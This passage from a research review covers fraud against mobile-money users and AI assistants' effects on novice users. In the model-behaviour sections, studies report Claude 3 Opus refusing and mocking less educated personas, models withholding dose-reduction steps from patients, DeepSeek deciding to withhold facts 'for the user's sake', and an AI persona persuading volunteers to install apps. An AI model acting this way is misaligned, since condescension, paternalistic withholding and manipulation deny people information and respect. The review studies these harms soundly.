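Weak evidence from Kenya suggests that lower exposure to fraud may not last. The share of users who encountered a fraud attempt within a year was 69 percent in 2021 and 70 percent in 2025, but it rose among women and among poorer, middle-aged and less educated users. Fraudsters may have reached more of these users as mobile money became part of daily life. But the change could also have come from IPA's switch from phone interviews in 2021 to interviews in markets in 2025. In Uganda, by contrast, the share rose from 49 to 61 percent, with the largest increases among younger, better educated and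 less poor users.

Experiments such as the test of tips in Kenya remove differences in exposure by having everyone judge the same messages. But participants don't risk their savings, and they are already on guard because they are reading the messages for a researcher.

### What people don't notice or don't tell

A survey can count a fraud attempt only if the person recognised it. Someone who deletes a text message she cannot read may have avoided a fraud without knowing it, and she will truthfully tell an interviewer that nothing happened.

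Comparing countries suggests that people overlook or forget many fraud attempts. Among those who reported an attempt in the past year, about 7 percent lost money in Tanzania and 44 percent did in the Philippines. Many Filipinos who met only failed attempts probably did not mention them. Filipinos are unlikely to be six times as easy to deceive, particularly as most of those whom fraudsters contacted said it usually happened more than once a month. If less educated people fail to report such attempts more often than others, their true exposure is higher than the surveys show.

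Figures on losses should be more reliable than figures on attempted fraud, because people are less likely to overlook missing money than a strange call. In Uganda, better educated users reported both more attempts and more losses. If less educated users had merely failed to notice attempts, the gap should appear only in reported attempts.

But people do not always know why they lost money. Six percent of Ugandan respondents had lost money from their accounts in the past year for reasons other than fraud, unexpected fees or overcharging, and more than a quarter of these people, about 16 of the 1,001 respondents, could not say what had happened. If all 16 were unrecognised victims of fraud, the share of respondents who lost money to fraud would rise from 9 percent to less than 11 percent. In the extreme case that all 16 were also among the roughly 310 respondents with no secondary schooling,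 that group's rate would rise by about 5 percentage points, which might be enough to reverse the Ugandan pattern.

Surveys may also miss victims who are too ashamed to tell interviewers about a fraud. In Uganda, 70 percent of the victims who did tell them had felt embarrassed or ashamed. If less educated victims are more ashamed, surveys will understate their losses. But educated people may find it more humiliating to admit that a stranger fooled them.

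Complaint records would be worse evidence because only 12 percent of Tanzanians and 22 percent of Ugandans had formally reported the last fraud attempt they encountered.

### Who is missing from the surveys

The interviewers met only people who visit markets and had used phone-based finance in the past year. People with no phone or an empty mobile wallet have little or nothing to lose directly, but those who rely on a relative's account might be cheated through it without being counted as users. The sample would also miss anyone who gave up mobile money after a fraud more than a year earlier. If novices are quicker to give up, those who remain will make novices look safer than they are.

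People in the survey samples had about as much schooling as mobile money users nationally, except in Bangladesh. In Kenya, 78 percent of the sample had at least some secondary education, compared with 76 percent of users in the nationally representative Findex survey. The figures were 69 and 71 percent in Uganda, 43 percent in both surveys in Tanzania, and 81 and 70 percent in Bangladesh. The samples therefore represent current users with little schooling fairly well, but they provide almost no information about people who are about to start using mobile money.

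The choice of sample can affect the results considerably. In the Ugandan trial of the voice game, 7.1 percent of the comparison group lost money within six months, compared with only 9 percent of the market sample within a year. Women in the trial lost money more often than men, a gap that did not appear in the market survey.

### How much a loss hurts

CGAP's *Fraud in Digital Finance* reports that the median loss to fraud in Uganda equalled 23 percent of a household's monthly income. The survey covered two cities and two rural districts, though CGAP calls it national. Blackmon and colleagues divided the median loss, $22, by the median household income in those regions (which implies an income of about $96 a month), not by the victims' own incomes. Since Ugandan victims tended to be urban and better educated, their households probably earned more than the median, and the typical victim probably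 lost less than 23 percent of a month's income.

Comparing countries on this measure is also misleading. The median loss was 6 percent of monthly household income in Bangladesh and 10 percent of monthly income per person in the Philippines. For a Philippine household of four, the loss would be about 2.5 percent of household income. The Bangladeshi figure also uses average household income, which is usually higher than the median and makes the loss look smaller.

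These figures don't show whether poorer victims lose a larger share of their income. A $22 loss would be 44 percent of a month's income for a household that earns $50 a month and 11 percent for one that earns $200. But a household that earns $50 may rarely have $22 in its wallet. To compare the burden, researchers would need each victim's loss and income, but the published medians combine rich and poor victims.

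The medians also do not reflect the largest losses. Kenyan respondents lost an average of $9.08 to fraud over the year, including those who lost nothing. Because 14 percent of them lost money, the average loss per victim was about $65, more than three times the $19 median. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the median is for one incident and the average is for a whole year. Still, some victims evidently lose far more than $19, and the reports do not show who they are.

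The best evidence that inexperienced users suffer more from the same loss is indirect. IPA asked people whether, in an emergency, they could raise a sum equal to 5 percent of annual national income per person. In Uganda this was $52, and 51 percent would have struggled to raise it within a month. Women and younger, poorer and less financially literate people would have struggled most. In Kenya, it was women and rural, poor and less educated people. For someone who could not raise $52 in a month, losing $22 may mean missing a school payment or running out of stock to sell.

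Distress follows a partly similar pattern. Almost all victims in Uganda and Tanzania felt anxious or angry, and in both countries the emotional effects were worse among rural and less financially literate victims. Women reported worse effects than men in Uganda and the other three countries. These comparisons rest on a few hundred victims at most. They also don't account for the sums lost, so it is unclear whether less financially literate victims reacted more strongly to equal losses or had lost more.

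Some victims stop using the service, which protects them from further fraud but also deprives them of its benefits. The table shows what victims said they did after the fraud.

| | Became more cautious | Used all services less | Stopped using the service entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 92% | 8% | 3% |
| Uganda | 88% | 10% | 7% |
| Tanzania | 88% | 13% | 5% |
| Bangladesh | 68% | 16% | 10% |
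| Philippines | 85% | 15% | 9% |

CGAP reports that 11 percent of victims in Peru stopped using digital finance and 25 percent used it less. The figures in the table are probably too low, since people who had quit all digital finance more than a year earlier could not take part. They also do not separate novices from other victims, so they do not show whether novices are more likely to quit. A shopkeeper who quits mobile money may lose customers and have to carry cash, which could cost her more over a year than the fraud did. Kenyans may quit less often because they trust the system more, or because it is hard to do business there without it.

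### What "hardest" would mean for AI assistants

The claim that fraud falls hardest on inexperienced users can mean that more of them lose money, that each attempt is more likely to succeed against them, or that a given loss does them more damage. The surveys give little support to the first claim and cannot test the second. The third is plausible, especially for people without savings, but the evidence for it is indirect. Training might help people who are easier to deceive, but it would do little for those who are no easier to deceive than others but cannot afford the loss. Getting their money back would help them more, and in Uganda better educated and more financially literate victims were more likely to recover their money.

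A study of assistants would first have to distinguish between the kinds of inexperience that the fraud surveys combine or leave out. Researchers could give participants a short reading test, have them do a few tasks on a phone, and ask how long they have been online. They would also need to recruit from households, because a list of an assistant's active users would miss people who stopped using it after a bad answer.

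Exposure to an assistant's mistakes should be easier to measure than exposure to fraud, because the assistant can keep a record of every question and answer. With users' consent, experts could check a sample of answers, so the count of mistakes would not depend on users noticing them. On a shared phone, researchers would also have to find out who asked each question.

Researchers would then have to measure the other factors in expected harm, from whether the user acted on a wrong answer to how much she recovered, and compare the remaining loss with her income and savings. Part of this would be easier if the assistant acted on the user's behalf, since payment records would show what it did. Researchers would still need a comparison group without the assistant, because novices also lose money to bad advice from neighbours and shopkeepers.

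Such a study would have to be large. If 6 percent of experienced users and 9 percent of novices suffered a serious loss in a year, researchers would need about 1,200 people in each group, or more than twice as many as IPA interviewed in any one country, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They could start more cheaply by studying fraud with existing data. IPA's *Financial Consumer Protection Surveys* page provides the individual answers from these surveys and from others in Ethiopia and Nigeria. Combining data from several countries would give researchers enough victims to compare losses among people with different schooling who met similar numbers of fraud attempts.

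## Whether novice users get worse answers and act on them

AI assistants could harm novice users more than experienced ones if they give novices worse answers, or if novices are more likely to act on bad answers. Researchers have tested the first possibility by asking models the same questions on behalf of different people. Newer models seem to react less to signs of low schooling than 2024 models did. But they often leave out important information when someone asks for a simple answer, and assistants still mishear and mistranslate some languages that novice users speak. The second possibility is harder to judge because nobody appears to have measured it directly.

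### The same question from different people

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of an invented user. The users differed in education, English proficiency and country of origin. For comparison, the models also answered every question without a biography. The questions were the 817 items in TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ.

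On the misconception questions, all three models gave significantly fewer correct answers when the biography described someone with little schooling or a non-native speaker of English. The drop was largest when both applied. The evidence from the science questions was weaker. Claude 3 Opus did clearly worse for less educated users, Llama 3 did worse for non-native speakers by a lenient statistical standard, and chance could explain GPT-4's small drop. The MIT News article about the work overstates these results by reporting significant drops for all three models on both sets of questions.

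The user's country mattered less than their education. Among highly educated invented users, Claude did significantly worse for Iranians, while the other two models performed about equally well for Americans, Iranians and Chinese. Claude also did worse on average for women than for men.

The models differed most in how often they refused to answer.

| | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for a less educated, non-native speaker |
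|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | Almost 11% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

At least on the science questions, the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, so Claude's extra refusals account for part of its lower accuracy. A refusal is usually less dangerous than a false answer, although the user may then turn to a worse source. The researchers judged 43.74 percent of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. In some, Claude imitated broken English, and in one it said the question was outside "your life experiences in your small village". It also refused to discuss anatomy and women's health with some less educated foreign users, though it answered the same questions for other users.

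These results have several limits. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a language model to write most of the biographies, and they acknowledge that such biographies tend towards caricature. Few people introduce themselves to an assistant with a biography. All the questions were in English. The AAAI conference published the paper in 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024.

### What newer models leave out

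In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on six models, including Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They put descriptions of the user before factual questions and found that descriptions suggesting a lower reading level reduced accuracy, mainly in older Claude Sonnet models. Their example of the lowest reading level is a young student who likes learning about famous doctors, so the test may reveal more about how models treat children than about how they treat adults who read with difficulty.

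*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) is the closest repetition on current models, and it looks at omissions. Many assistants save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. Cahyono changed those notes while keeping the question and the user's circumstances the same. The 100 scenarios are everyday decisions about subjects such as health, money and safety, and each has two or three points that the user needs to know. For example, someone with an attached garage might ask where to put a petrol generator during a power cut, without mentioning carbon monoxide.

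Adding a note that the user had left school at 15 or spoke English as a second language barely changed what the answers left out, but adding a note that the user wanted simple answers changed it a great deal. The table shows the share of answers that omitted at least one essential point.

| | Neutral notes | Notes say "Prefers short, simple answers" | User asks to keep it simple |
|---|---|---|---|
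| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 26% |

When the notes recorded a preference for short answers, 78 to 96 percent of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Every sentence in such an answer can be true, so a careful reader would find nothing to question.

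The notes led to omissions mainly by making answers shorter. Across all five models, notes that described the user as anxious or as preferring short answers made an essential omission 14 percentage points more likely, but only 3 points more likely among answers of the same length. A short answer can still contain a warning, as when Gemini answered the generator question in 23 words and included advice to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house. But a phone service has to keep all its answers short, so every caller may face some of the risk that Cahyono found among people who asked for short answers.

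When a user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers and forms during a conversation about something like a dinner menu or a parking form, all five models usually saved the remark in their notes on the user. Four of them later left out essential points more often on unrelated subjects, by 5 to 14 percentage points. Much of that increase may have come from simply having had an earlier conversation, because only DeepSeek did clearly worse than after the same conversation without the remark. DeepSeek's written reasoning suggests that the description of the user did affect its answers. The reasoning included a decision to withhold specific information for the user's sake in 61 to 78 percent of cases when the notes described an anxious user, compared with 1 percent when the notes were neutral.

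A preference for short answers also led some models to make choices for the user that depend on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. Gemini named an option without explaining the trade-off in 38 percent of such answers, DeepSeek in 33 percent, and GPT-6 Luna in 3 percent. With neutral notes, no model did this more than 3 percent of the time.

Cahyono tested inexpensive models, and other language models wrote the scenarios and judged the answers. Only he reviewed the scenarios, and he is not an expert in their subjects. The omissions also made little difference when GPT-6 Luna played the user and described what it would do next. The model could probably fill the gaps from its own knowledge. A person who has never used a generator has less knowledge to draw on, but nobody has repeated the test with human readers.

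### Plain wording and medical advice

People who read with difficulty may never ask for a simple answer, but the way they write could have an effect similar to asking for one. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 low-risk health questions, each written in technical and plain versions in English and Chinese. Every model gave less complete answers to the plainly worded questions, though two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

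Plain wording made answers slightly worse, by 0.117 points on a five-point scale of missing information. That is equivalent to about one answer in nine dropping a full point. The gap between the best and worst models was nearly seven times as large, so a novice user would gain more from a better model than from learning medical terms. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the missing information changed anyone's decisions.

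Models sometimes withhold more from laypeople when the information is risky. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) compared models' replies to patients and doctors. In one case, a patient who takes a high dose of Xanax has ten days of pills left and cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus warned the patient not to stop suddenly and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription, but it refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose, which it gave to a psychiatrist asking about the same case. Across the audited cases, when safety training made necessary steps sensitive, the share of those steps that models mentioned was 13.1 percentage points lower for laypeople than for doctors. There was no clear difference for other steps.

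These cases exaggerate how often the problem occurs, because Gringras chose situations where caution and medical need conflict. In every pair, the patient's and doctor's questions also differed in wording and in at least one medical detail. Some of the caution was reasonable, since he states in his reference answer that ten days is too short for a safe full reduction. Still, a patient who cannot reach a doctor loses more from a refusal than one who can.

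AI models give worse help with writing when the request is in clumsy English. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (*Lost in Translation*, 2026) translated Chinese requests into English at several levels of fluency and tested 34 models with freely downloadable weights on a sample of 5,000. The models mostly did not copy spelling or grammar mistakes, but poorly organised requests with a limited vocabulary produced replies with the same weaknesses. Replies scored 0.12 to 0.42 points higher out of five when one aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary, went from the worst level to the best. A trader who writes clumsy English may therefore get a weaker complaint letter to her bank than a more fluent customer would.

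Training a model to write more simply can make its answers easier to read but less accurate, as it often did with health answers in *RephQA* (2025). One answer about cholesterol drugs named only statins and referred to several other types only with a vague phrase.

This reference counts an answer as wrong if it leaves out something essential. The two invented users described earlier each had a 5 percent chance of a wrong answer. Suppose the novice asks for simple answers and her chance triples, roughly as it did with Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna when their notes recorded that preference. Even if she were as cautious as the experienced user and recovered the same share of her losses, she would lose an average of $0.60 per question while he lost $0.20. She could therefore suffer more harm without relying on the assistant any more than he does. But nobody has established how often novice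 users ask for simpler answers.

### How mushrooms became mosquitoes

People who speak to an assistant also risk getting an answer to a different question from the one they asked. Collis and colleagues describe a case in Hindi where the speech model transcribed the word for "mushroom", which some people pronounce "mushraum", as the similar-sounding "machchharon". The translation model turned that into "mosquitoes", so the system searched its farming documents for mosquitoes and produced an irrelevant answer. As with the bean farmer's call described earlier, one error can lead to advice about the wrong thing even if the remaining steps all work properly.

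Spelling variations cause similar errors. Hindi speakers write the word for paddy as "dhaan" or "dhan", and two of the best translation systems, from Google and the Indian government's Bhashini programme, translate some of these spellings as "money".

A caller who asks about mushrooms and hears about mosquitoes will probably realise something went wrong, but she is less likely to notice if the system mishears a quantity or drops the word "not". Developers also notice absurd errors more easily, so published examples may make speech errors look easier to catch than they are.

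Testing one component can give a false sense of how well the whole service works. For Gikuyu, a language of central Kenya, Digital Green and two partners collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers. They trained the best Gikuyu speech recognition model available at the time, but results became much worse when they added translation. Part of the problem may have been the mark that Gikuyu writers put above some vowels. The speech models did not always use the same mark as the test data. A Gikuyu speaker can ignore such differences, but the translation models produced substantially different translations depending on the mark.

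Good results in English are therefore weak evidence that a Gikuyu-speaking farmer will hear good answers. Agronomists in Kenya and India rated several models highly on farming questions, with no significant differences between the models, but the questions were in English. Collis and colleagues report that GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier model o3 brought large improvements on some tasks in certain languages with little digital text, though not in all such languages. Models that process speech directly could also remove some of the steps that introduce errors.

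### Accuracy outside English

Even when a model receives the right question, its answers may be less accurate in the user's language than in English. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) reports worse answers outside English to 54 school-level factual questions. *Beg to Differ* (2025) gives several models' results on the same exam questions in different languages. The table shows the percentage each model answered correctly in English and Hindi.

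| | Business ethics, English | Business ethics, Hindi | European history, English | European history, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.0 | 76.5 | 86.1 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0 | 71.9 | 84.9 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.4 | 67.2 | 83.0 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.5 | 72.4 | 85.4 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning first | 83.0 | 82.9 | 86.7 | 82.3 |

All five models did worse in Hindi in both business ethics and history, by between 0.1 and 14 percentage points. When Qwen3 reasoned before answering, its gap in business ethics almost disappeared, but its gap in history remained. In a third subject, general facts about the world, two models scored slightly higher in Hindi. Each subject has fewer than 200 questions, so chance could explain the smaller gaps. None of these models is among today's strongest. Hindi also has far more digital text than Bhojpuri or most African languages.

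In the tests by Xu and colleagues, four of the five models gave somewhat more complete medical answers in Chinese than in English, so English does not always have the advantage. A large supply of text and attention from a developer can apparently close the gap with English for a major language.

Comparable figures for African languages are harder to find. Collis and colleagues point out that little is known about how current systems perform in smaller languages, and that many existing tests contain errors. Safety is even less certain. Developers do much of their safety training in English and a few other major languages, so warnings and refusals may be less reliable in other languages. An operator whose service works well in Swahili therefore needs to test it separately in Gikuyu before offering it in that language.

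### Health workers and the authority of AI

The idea that novice users trust AI too much comes largely from research in India, especially on community health workers known as ASHAs. India has more than a million ASHAs, who are local women with two to four weeks of training. They often assumed that an AI system could not be wrong, and many misread the simple visual explanations that came with a diagnosis. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out that the first of these findings predates language models. Those workers were judging an unfamiliar technology rather than a chatbot they had used and seen make mistakes.

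In a later experiment, *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) showed ASHAs imagined situations with chatbot advice presented in different ways. According to Sehgal and colleagues, the workers preferred advice in the form of a story to plain information, but stories also led them to accept the advice uncritically when the situation was ambiguous. An assistant that speaks warmly and gives examples may therefore be easier to understand, but it may also make users less likely to question its advice.

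Earlier research reviewed by Wadhwa and colleagues found that health workers valued AI output, even when they could not follow the explanation, because it made their own advice more convincing to patients. Similarly, when Sehgal and colleagues showed 20 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan a chatbot meant only for practising difficult conversations, several proposed playing its voice to families or asking it for medical information. If a worker passes on a wrong answer this way, the family hears it from both an AI and a neighbour they trust.

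These studies don't show that less educated people rely on AI more than others do, because they included only health workers, with no doctors or university graduates judging the same output for comparison. *ASHABot* (2024) also warns that health workers unfamiliar with AI tend to depend on it heavily, but it cites earlier research for this rather than measuring it.

Trust in AI may be high in India generally. For *"Because AI is 100% right and safe"* (2022), Kapania, Siy and colleagues interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459. About 79 percent of those surveyed said they would accept decisions made by AI. The researchers use the term "AI authority" for AI's power to influence people who have little evidence that it works. Some participants blamed themselves when a system failed. In interviews for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), respondents linked this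 authority to a belief that AI is neutral and free of human involvement.

Self-blame matters for safety because a user who thinks she asked badly will not complain about a wrong answer. But both studies predate ChatGPT, and they describe attitudes, which may not match behaviour. High trust across a country also can't show whether people who struggle to read trust AI more than their neighbours do.

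### When the wrong advice is the familiar one

*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) comes closest to testing how schooling affects whether people accept wrong advice. In 2024, the researchers showed 100 adults on a large workplace campus in Bangalore pairs of conversations with medical chatbots. Both chatbots made the same correct diagnosis, but one then followed medical guidelines while the other recommended a treatment that is common in India and wrong for the case.

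| | Advice that follows guidelines | Familiar but wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Adult with a cold | Rest, fluids, steam, and paracetamol for a higher fever | Rest, fluids, steam and five days of antibiotics |
| Toddler with viral diarrhoea | Rehydration solution and zinc | Rehydration solution and medicine to stop the diarrhoea |
| Young woman with tension headaches | Painkillers by mouth if the pain is severe | A painkiller injection |

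Participants said which advice they would accept. Researchers read the conversations aloud to anyone uncomfortable reading, making this one of the few studies open to people with low literacy. Among participants with twelve years of schooling or less, 28 percent chose the correct chatbot in at least two of the three cases, compared with 64 percent of university graduates.

Less educated people rejected one chatbot and accepted another, mostly by comparing each with a visit to the doctor, so this large gap does not show that they trusted AI more. Several thought that advice to rest was not treatment. Their standard was reasonable given their experience, since Raghunath and colleagues cite a study in which up to 45 percent of prescriptions at 13 Indian hospitals departed from standard recommendations. Only a few comments showed faith in the machine itself, such as "if it is a technology, it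 will not say wrong things".

The researchers repeated the exercise with 100 other people and added a short explanation to the correct advice. In the cold example, the correct chatbot told users that antibiotics treat bacterial infections, not colds. Overall, 85 percent preferred the correct chatbot, but less educated participants still chose it less often than graduates. The paper's effect size corresponds to about 72 percent of less educated participants and 97 percent of graduates, although another statistic in the paper implies a wider gap. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two rounds, so some of the improvement could reflect differences between the two sets of participants.

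These explanations may have worked better than those that confused health workers because they addressed the treatment people expected rather than how the AI reached its conclusion. Some participants still found the extra information tiring or thought a real doctor would not have offered it. Nobody in the study was ill, and all participants worked or studied at the same institution. A parent with a sick child may care more about a quick cure, or may check more carefully.

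### Correct answers that don't get through

People can also make wrong decisions after getting correct advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Oxford in which about 1,300 people were asked to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios and what to do about it. Some used a chatbot and the others used whatever they normally would. The chatbots identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same chatbots identified relevant conditions in fewer than 35 percent of cases, no better than the comparison group.

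Too much trust in the chatbot cannot explain most of this loss, because people who copied a correct answer would have done very well. Some of the loss must have come from what people told the chatbot, how it replied and how they understood the reply. The participants were British and not novice users. People who have trouble describing symptoms in writing might do worse, but the trial didn't test that. It also used models from 2024, and current ones may be better at prompting users for missing details.

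*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) cites a large trial in which up to 79 percent of participants followed a model's advice after one 20-minute conversation, even on decisions that were hard to reverse. Their well-being was no better two to three weeks later. If most people already act on such advice, novice users can't act on it much more often, and they may differ more in how well they choose which advice to follow.

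### Doubt, low use and second opinions

There is also evidence that novice users rely on assistants less than the research on trust suggests. Some may not use them much, as seemed true of the teachers without degrees in Sierra Leone. People who use an assistant less see fewer wrong answers, but using it less doesn't help them recognise the wrong answers they do see.

Users also don't always follow the advice they ask for. The Kenyan survey of FarmerChat users described earlier implies that only about a third acted in line with the assistant's latest reply, and some of them might have done the same thing anyway. Others lacked the money or supplies, or asked a dealer first. These users had more schooling than most farmers, so the figure for people who read with difficulty could be higher or lower.

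Trust and worry often coexist. In *Nteasee* (2024), a study of attitudes to AI in health care in Africa, between 74 and 78 percent of general-public respondents said they would be likely to trust a health intervention that used AI, yet 47 percent were at least moderately concerned about such uses. A survey that asked only one of these questions would be misleading. Users can also seek a second opinion, but this protects them only if the person they ask knows better. Some of the people in Bangalore said they would see a doctor after hearing from the chatbot, but this was because they thought it had given them the correct advice and they wanted a prescription.

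Trust may also be a poor predictor of how often disadvantaged users turn to AI. Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed 1,343 people in seven rich countries who used AI for emotional support. Among better educated and richer people, those who trusted the assistant more also used it more. Among older and poorer people, use depended on practical benefits, such as support at any hour, rather than trust. Someone with no other source of help may use an assistant she doubts. The survey measured how often people used AI, so it can't show whether they acted on wrong answers.

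### Whether anyone has measured a literacy gap

So far, the claim that low literacy makes people rely too much on AI is an inference. The studies of health workers found excessive trust but had no comparison group, and the surveys measured attitudes, not behaviour. The Bangalore study compared people with different levels of schooling and included wrong advice, but participants saw the right answer beside the wrong one, whereas users of an assistant normally see only one answer. The Kenyan trial of an AI business mentor found that weaker business owners received similar advice but made worse choices about which of it to follow. However, it grouped people by business performance, not literacy.

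The inference is plausible, because people with more schooling often have more knowledge to check an answer against. But schooling can also give people the confidence to follow advice without asking anyone, and someone with little money may check carefully because she can't afford a mistake. The example of a novice user who acts on 60 percent of wrong answers, three times the experienced user's rate, remains hypothetical.

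To measure the gap, researchers would need to record how often people act on right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose one woman acts on 90 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones, while another acts on 50 percent and 40 percent. The first acts on more wrong answers but is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If each asks 100 questions and gets 5 wrong answers, the first acts on 3 of the wrong ones and about 86 of the right ones, and the second on 2 and about 48. The second woman makes one fewer mistake but acts on about 38 fewer right answers. If the first reads with difficulty and the second does not, researchers who counted only mistakes would blame low literacy for overreliance, even though the first woman judges the answers better.

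## Scams and manipulation that involve AI assistants

The wrong answers and misunderstandings discussed so far were mostly unintended, but some people deliberately use AI against others. Criminals use it to write messages to their targets, and some pass off a fake app as an assistant. The company behind a real assistant can instruct it to favour a product or an opinion. If an assistant makes payments, a scammer can trick it, or it can pay the wrong person by mistake. All of this happens or could soon happen to novice users, but there is very little evidence on whether it harms them more than other people.

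### Scam centres that write with AI

Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a man from southern India, to a scam centre in Myanmar. He had four days there to make each target fall in love with "Ella", a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. He told his story to the Associated Press, which investigated with the US television programme Frontline (*How global scammers use US tech to fleece people*, ABC News, 2026). Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month. That is about 1,700 a day, so most can have received little more than a greeting. The article calls them all victims but doesn't report how many lost money.

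Some scammers have used software built on American AI models, chiefly ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that examined such software with AP, found one tool that translates more than 100 languages and another that manages conversations on 15 platforms and writes automatic replies. A role-play chatbot helps scammers sound like experts in fields they know nothing about. Scammers who bought these tools took in tens of millions of dollars, but nobody knows how much they would have taken without the software. The Journal's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* points out that the software also has legitimate uses, which makes it harder to ban.

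*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 31 July 2026) reports that OpenAI banned a network of ChatGPT accounts used in a similar operation, probably based in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city. The network used ChatGPT to invent romantic partners and investment experts, translate messages, and produce images of forged documents. Some of its members posed as police and demanded fines for crimes their targets had not committed. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Its messages mention individuals losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses. OpenAI sees only what scammers do on its own service, so the operation may have been larger.

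These scams are mostly old frauds carried out with better tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the groups the company banned were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones. A trader who has learned never to pay a fee to collect a prize is therefore still protected against prize scams when AI writes the message.

Scam centres also target people who are not wealthy professionals. Koorimannil's targets included a widowed tailor in Kurdistan, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a security guard in Poland. Their jobs are not evidence of how well they read or how long they had been online, and neither AP nor OpenAI compares the losses of experienced and inexperienced internet users.

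### An AI friend that asks for a favour

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that AI could do scammers' work better than people. It studies scams in which someone builds a friendship or romance over weeks of messages, then steers the victim into a fake investment. The paper draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them survivors of trafficking. All 34 of those interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff only made contact with victims and built trust, work that a language model could take over.

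In one study, researchers asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two strangers for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was an AI system that ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' methods, without any romance. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent of volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18 percent.

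Only 22 people completed the study, so these percentages represent about ten people and four people. The true rate for the AI could be from about a quarter to two thirds. On an exact test, the difference between the two rates would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only if all four people also installed the AI's app. If one of them did not, it would fall just short.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The AI recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and some volunteers may simply have found the productivity app more useful. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice. Another ten people enrolled but withdrew before the end, for reasons the researchers consider unrelated to the study. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger.

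The evidence on trust is stronger. Volunteers rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human partners, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and sent it between 70 and 80 percent of their messages. One called it "a very good listener". Most of the volunteers had university degrees, and all said they were proficient in English. The experiment shows that education does not prevent people from trusting an AI that poses as a friend, but it can't show whether people with less schooling trust it more.

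### What changes for a novice user

AI probably increases the risk of scams most for people who speak languages that few international criminals know. In early 2025, OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that translated between Urdu and English for job scams that make people pay before collecting their supposed wages. *Operation “Wrong Number”* (OpenAI, 2025) describes similar job offers in Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole, but OpenAI's summary lists the targets as people in the UK, so the languages don't prove that the messages reached East Africa. But *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fake dating agency in Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia, partly with an automated chatbot.

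The language barrier used to protect someone who reads only Kinyarwanda from nearly all criminals in places like Cambodia, but AI translation has removed that protection. Speakers of languages that AI handles badly, such as Gikuyu, may keep some of it for now, but the improvements that would make AI assistants useful to them would also help scammers write to them.

The standard tips tested in Kenya included looking out for spelling mistakes, which language models rarely make. People who read with difficulty probably never relied on spelling to recognise scams, so AI takes this advantage away from confident readers. That could narrow the gap between them and novice users while leaving everyone less safe.

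AI also lets scammers contact more people, including people they used to ignore. According to insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues, scammers drop people with little money early because weeks of conversation take so much labour. If each target costs $30 in labour and one in 20 pays, the scammer has to take $600 from each person who pays to break even. If AI reduced the cost to $1 per target, the scammer would need only $20 from each, and people with little money could be worth weeks of messages. The median loss to fraud in the five countries surveyed in 2025 was close to $20.

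These costs are invented, and the change may not have happened yet. Insiders told the researchers that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for AI by the message. They also expected senior staff to keep handling the last stage, when the victim hands over large sums.

Novice users will probably encounter more fraud attempts as a result, and so lose money more often. It is unknown whether they are more likely than others to fall for a given AI-written message. People who can't read at all may be harder to reach, because the operations described here work mainly by text, but convincing synthetic speech in their own languages would remove that barrier.

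### Fake assistants and fake AI apps

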